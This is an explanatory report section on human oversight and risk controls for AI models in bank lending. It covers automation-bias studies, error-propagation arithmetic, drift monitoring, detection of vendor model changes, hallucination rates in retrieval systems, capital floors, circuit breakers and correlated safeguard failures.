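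### Automation bias

People tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

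| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect against this. In the study, 457 clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the loss. The University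 of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted what was wrong with the biased models, such as their attention to low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians had the evidence on the screen but didn't use it.

A meta-analysis found that adding a person often makes a good model's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content, MIT Sloan reports. The comparison is demanding, since a combination can beat people alone and still do worse than the AI alone, but it is the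 right one for a bank that claims its officers make its model safer.

The most direct evidence about lending concerns discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Those advised by a discriminatory system were as likely to follow it as those advised by a system designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. This suggests that the professionals added some bias of their own. A bank therefore can't rely on a loan officer's review to catch discrimination and has to compare approval rates between groups, both before and after review.

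### Flawed advice from language models

Language models may make automation bias worse, because they present wrong advice as fluently as right advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that measured the effect of errors in such advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

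Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since only three cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much the errors lowered scores but not whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

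Some of the agreement with wrong advice isn't automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant ran in every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Physicians evidently made many of the same mistakes without help. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, because only 13 physicians took part.

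In the same study, physicians with the assistant were about 12 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three, although one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Advice can improve decisions on average while making people worse at catching its errors, and the second effect matters more for a bank that uses officers as a safeguard.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

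Explanations seem to make people agree with a model more, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations in words.

| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
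| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The apparent improvement in the last row comes entirely from more frequent agreement with advice that was usually right in this test. If only half of the advice had been right, the two overall figures would have been nearly the same, at 55.8% and 56.4%. An officer who reviews only low-scoring files may be getting advice that is right only about half the time.

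The best result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, some without AI and some with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gain was 5 points with a bare diagnosis and 2.5 points with a list of five possible diagnoses, and either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

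In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare output. These figures cast doubt on the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making people accept right answers, and the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The list of five diagnoses did harm, since radiologists who saw it followed the wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so people stop thinking of alternatives.

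Showing physicians the model's confidence had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light symbol. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

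The published summary doesn't separate flawed cases from sound ones, so the gain may not all come from rejecting errors. The ratings were averages from three other language models, so the gain also can't be credited to the model's own confidence. Those three models could easily disagree with an error a researcher had planted, but their ratings would be less useful against a mistake that all the models share.

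### Errors that reviewers do catch

Reviewers have done better when they could check the AI's advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers. A loan officer who checks extracted fields against a file does similar work.

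In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's answers. With the cardiologists' oversight, the assessments contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The confidence score refers 60% of the errors, or 30, to loan officers, who catch 70% of those, or 21. The other 29 take effect, so 2.9% of decisions still end in error. In general, if $e$ is the model's error rate, $r$ the share of errors referred and $c$ the share of referred errors that officers catch, the rate that remains is

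$$e(1-rc)$$

Even perfect officers would leave 20 errors, because those cases are never referred to them. If the officers caught only 35% of the referred errors, roughly the rate *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports with the fullest explanations, 39 errors would remain.

The formula also leaves out correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn. If officers review 200 referred files, 170 of those decisions are already correct. Wrongly changing 10% of them would add 17 errors and bring the total to 46, only four fewer than the original 50.

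*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance payments, makes a similar calculation. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are removed. With either figure lowered to 60%, only 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, but 24 or 25 did when reviewers also checked some cases in the ordinary way. A bank could likewise have officers check a random sample of the files its model scored as safe, since those contain 20 of the 50 errors.

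### Green's argument and the doubts of financial regulators

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. Green also argued that the policies, by assuming that people can, let a government agency adopt a faulty algorithm and cite the person who checks it as proof that it is safe. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

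Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025). A bank officer, for example, might have four minutes for each file, see the model's summary first, and approve a refusal based on someone else's arrears. The bank could show the applicant and the examiner the officer's signature. The officer would look careless, and the record would not name the people who set the four-minute limit.

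Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the plan for public approval. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if tests show it fails to prevent harm. Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, given how many errors reviewers caught in default judgments. But his conclusion still holds, because nobody can tell whether oversight works in a particular system without testing it.

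In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, questioned the value of a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead.

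Human review is difficult partly because of volume. If an AI agent takes 10,000 small actions a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 83 hours for every day of activity. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group that the Bank convenes made a similar point in June and suggested more testing of how systems respond to unexpected inputs.

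Making a senior manager responsible for the whole process would answer Green's complaint about blame, because the manager would have to account for the four-minute limit. But the manager would still need a way to catch errors, which for many lending decisions will include having people read files.

### Designing the reviewer's work

Defenders of human review say these experiments tested badly designed review. There is only weak evidence for one popular improvement, having the reviewer decide before seeing the model's advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared immediate advice with several arrangements in which people had to start the task first. None significantly improved overall performance. When people could ask for advice, those who asked were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong but worse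 when it was right.

Trials in medicine also haven't settled whether the AI or the physician should give the first opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

Deciding first also leaves a record of what the officer thought without the model. The bank can then count how often the model changed a right decision into a wrong one. It could also never show the officer the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy from combining human and AI judgments made independently. For example, if the officer and the model disagreed about a loan, the file could go to a second officer.

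A bank can test its reviewers by planting errors in the AI output they check. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In the lending example, officers with those rates would fix 13 errors and create 17. The experts also often did not change their own ratings after objecting to the AI's, so a bank should count corrected decisions as well as objections.

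A bank also has to plant enough errors to measure an officer's detection rate precisely. If an officer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Knowing it within ten points would take about 100 planted errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors measure only how well people detect the types of error that someone thought to plant. A bank that planted wrong incomes would not learn whether its officers notice another person's arrears wrongly recorded against an applicant.

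Caseload limits are sensible, but there is little direct evidence for them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links time pressure to excessive reliance on AI in some studies, but none of the trials described here varied the number of cases per reviewer. The closest field data come from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), which followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

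The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but a small increase in missed errors wouldn't show up in mortality. A bank that saw a similar fall in its officers' overrides could find out why by planting errors before and after the workload changed.

A bank can also reduce the caseload by choosing a model that is better at identifying its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 1,000 loan files, that difference would save the officers 96 reviews.

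## Monitoring, limits on use and automatic shut-off

Reviewers miss some errors, so a bank also needs to notice when a model has gone wrong and limit the damage. Monitoring, limits on use and automatic shut-off work even if nobody understands the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require some of these controls under their proposed waiver.

### What a bank can track

The figures in the table are invented.

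| What the bank tracks | Warning sign | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of self-employed applicants doubles | Within days |
| Outputs | The approval rate falls from 60% to 45% | Within days |
| Overrides | Officers reverse 12% of recommendations instead of 5% | Within weeks |
| Outcomes | 8% of new loans default instead of 5% | After a year or more |

The early signs are ambiguous. Approvals may fall because the model has changed or because applicants are weaker, and officers may reverse more recommendations because a new manager told them to be strict.

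Drift is a change in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that makes old test results less reliable. Banks often measure drift in inputs with the population stability index. They sort applicants into groups and compare each group's share in the original test data, $e_i$, with its share now, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If the self-employed go from 20% of applicants to 40%, the population stability index is 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.20 deserves a closer look. The index doesn't show whether the model handles self-employed applicants badly. It also wouldn't change if interest rates rose and the same kinds of applicants began to default more often.

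### The wait for outcomes

Suppose 5% of the loans a model approved used to default, and the true rate has risen to 8%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of known outcomes it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.84\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92}}{0.08 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 480$$

At 100 loans a month, the bank takes nearly five months to make 480 loans. If it then takes a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, the bank has all 480 outcomes after about 17 months. By then it has made about 1,700 loans at the higher default rate, with about 50 extra defaults. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 3,900 outcomes, or more than four years at the same pace, including the year's wait.

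This calculation treats the old 5% as exactly known. If the bank has to estimate it from an equal number of old loans, it needs about 1,060 of each.

Testing every month also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The bank can use a stricter test, but then it needs more outcomes to detect a real change.

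Monitoring is much faster when a model only extracts facts. A person who takes five minutes to check a file could check 480 in 40 hours.

### Silent changes by vendors

A bank that rents a model can also face a sudden, unannounced change. Vendors often sell access to a fixed version, but customers have had no practical way to check that it stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed an inexpensive test. They send a model the single letter "x" many times and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of its reply. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare the averages of two batches. They then pool the batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the one between the original batches. If random splits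 rarely do, the model or the equipment running it has probably changed.

The researchers tested 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach hosted models, every hour for more than four months. A 5% false alarm rate would have meant more than one false alarm a day for each endpoint, so they flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open models, which many companies host. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

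Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the model's text. It searches for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely, so that the reply at temperature zero alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the replies disappears. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

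Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so cost doesn't justify a bank's failure to run them. But the method works best at temperature zero, which some vendors no longer let customers set. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint.

An alarm only signals that the bank has to retest the model. It is better to have a contract that fixes the version and gives the bank enough notice of its retirement to test the replacement. The bank could keep 500 old files with checked answers and run both versions on them several times. If repeated runs of the old version disagree on three files, but the new version changes the decision on 15, an officer should read those 15. Comparing only overall accuracy could miss these changes, since two versions can both be right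 95% of the time but fail on different applicants.

### Limits on tasks and amounts

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank document what a system is for, what data it may access, what actions it may take, and when to suspend it. Documenting these limits doesn't enforce them. A model instructed never to send a payment may still try, but the attempt will fail if the model's account has no access to the payment system.

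Staff can also start using a model for tasks beyond its intended use. An officer who likes a model's summaries of loan files may start asking it which applicants to refuse. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies recommend further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use, although their guidance doesn't cover generative AI.

A cap on transaction size limits the loss from a single mistake but not the total loss from repeated mistakes. If the model may approve loans of up to $10,000, the same error in 300 applications could put $3 million at risk. Adding a daily limit of $200,000 would allow only 20 such loans a day, which gives the bank time to notice the error.

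### Answers restricted to supplied documents

A bank can also tell a language model to answer only from documents the bank supplies. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The passages make a supported answer more likely but don't stop the model from writing something else, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe the technique as a way to confine the output to those documents.

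In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, pairing each of two search methods with each of four models, on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and counted those that the evidence did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on civil law and 20% of those on data protection. Only 1% to 2% of its claims were unsupported, but its data protection answers contained 18 claims on average. The worst systems, built on a small Llama model, made unsupported claims in nearly half their answers.

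GPT-5's rates rose to 22% and 36% with the other search method, so a bank should test the search program and the model together. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, but vendors' assurances are a poor guide. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

Long documents increase the risk that a model will invent an answer. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, found that with 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open models invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested at that length did so more than 10% of the time. A bank can reduce the risk by sending the model only the relevant pages, but the search program may leave out a page that matters.

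### The output floor in capital rules

Capital rules limit how far a bank can rely on its own model's result. Under the international standard known as Basel III, a bank's minimum capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Some banks may calculate this total with their own models. The output floor prevents the result from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives:

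$$\text{Total used} = \max(\text{model},\; 0.725 \times \text{standard method})$$

If the model computes 60 where the standard method gives 100, the bank has to use the floor of 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, that raises its minimum capital from 4.8 to 5.8. If the model computes 80, the floor has no effect.

The floor limits the harm from a model that underestimates risk, whatever the reason. But if the right figure is 90, 72.5 is still too low. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a serious underestimate for one type of loan can go unnoticed if the bank's other models are cautious.

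Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models but don't propose a number. With a hypothetical floor of 85%, the bank in the example would need capital for 85, even if 60 were correct. This would protect better against a bad model, but it would also give the bank less reason to build an accurate one.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a model automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Defaults happen too late to trigger it, so the bank has to use a measurement it can see immediately, such as the number of approvals.

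Suppose the model decides 200 applications a day and normally approves 60% of them, or 120. A breaker that trips when approvals are at least 14 above or below 120 will trip by chance alone about a dozen times in a year of 250 working days. Widening the limit to 21 reduces this to less than once a year. But if a fault then turned ten refusals a day into approvals, the breaker would take more than three weeks on average to trip. The bank can add triggers for rare events, such as an approval for someone with no recorded income.

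After an automatic shut-off, applicants still need decisions. The scorecard could take over, or loan officers could decide the applications themselves. At half an hour each, 200 applications would keep about 13 officers busy all day, and a bank that cut its lending staff because of the model may no longer have that many. Another model on the same vendor's servers would be a poor fallback, since one fault could affect both. The right fallback also depends on the task. Pausing loan decisions delays applicants, while pausing a fraud detector lets fraudulent payments through unless another check replaces it.

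The bank should decide in advance who may restart the model, and should not choose a manager whose sales targets suffer while the model is off. Before restarting it, that person should know what triggered the shut-off, see the model pass the bank's fixed test files, and have officers recheck the decisions made since the fault began. An automatic restart would be risky, since the approval rate could return to normal simply because the scorecard had taken over.

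### A fault that no automatic stop caught

A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 shows how a problem can fail to set off this kind of trigger. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from 5 August the company's systems sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse responses. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. By then the misrouting had lasted 26 days, and no automatic mechanism had stopped it. Many users still saw normal performance, so user reports contradicted one another.

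Staying on a fixed model version would not have protected a customer, because the fault was in how requests were routed. A trigger based on the average error rate would not have helped much either. In a hypothetical case where the fault doubled the error rate on misrouted requests from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would have been 5.04% at the start and 5.8% in the worst hour. Detecting even the 5.8% rate would have taken about 6,000 checked answers. About 185 checked answers from the affected servers would have been enough, but only the vendor could have sorted answers by server.

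### Safeguards that fail together

A bank with several safeguards may be tempted to multiply their miss rates. Suppose an automatic check misses 20% of a model's errors and a human reviewer misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of errors get past both. In general, however, the share is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{check misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{check misses})$$

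If the reviewer misses 80% of the errors that the check missed, 16% of all errors get through. The table shows what happens to 100 errors in that case.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check catches | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Check misses | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | **70** | **30** | **100** |

The check still misses 20 errors and the reviewer still misses 30. Testing each safeguard separately would therefore give the same results whether 6% or 16% of errors got through. The bank has to put the same planted errors through both and count the ones that neither catches.

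Some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Safeguards can also rely on the same information. If a credit report lists someone else's arrears by mistake, an automatic check and an officer who both rely on that report will miss the error. A safeguard can even weaken the next one, as when an officer reads a file less carefully because it has passed the automatic check. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies warn of a similar problem with models, several of which can go wrong at once if they share data, assumptions or methods.

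For this reason, a weak safeguard that uses different information can catch more of the remaining errors than a strong one that repeats the same work. If the bank added a second officer who read the same files and missed 90% of the 16 errors that got through, about 14 would remain. If it instead asked applicants to confirm the arrears on their files, and this caught only half of the errors, eight would remain.
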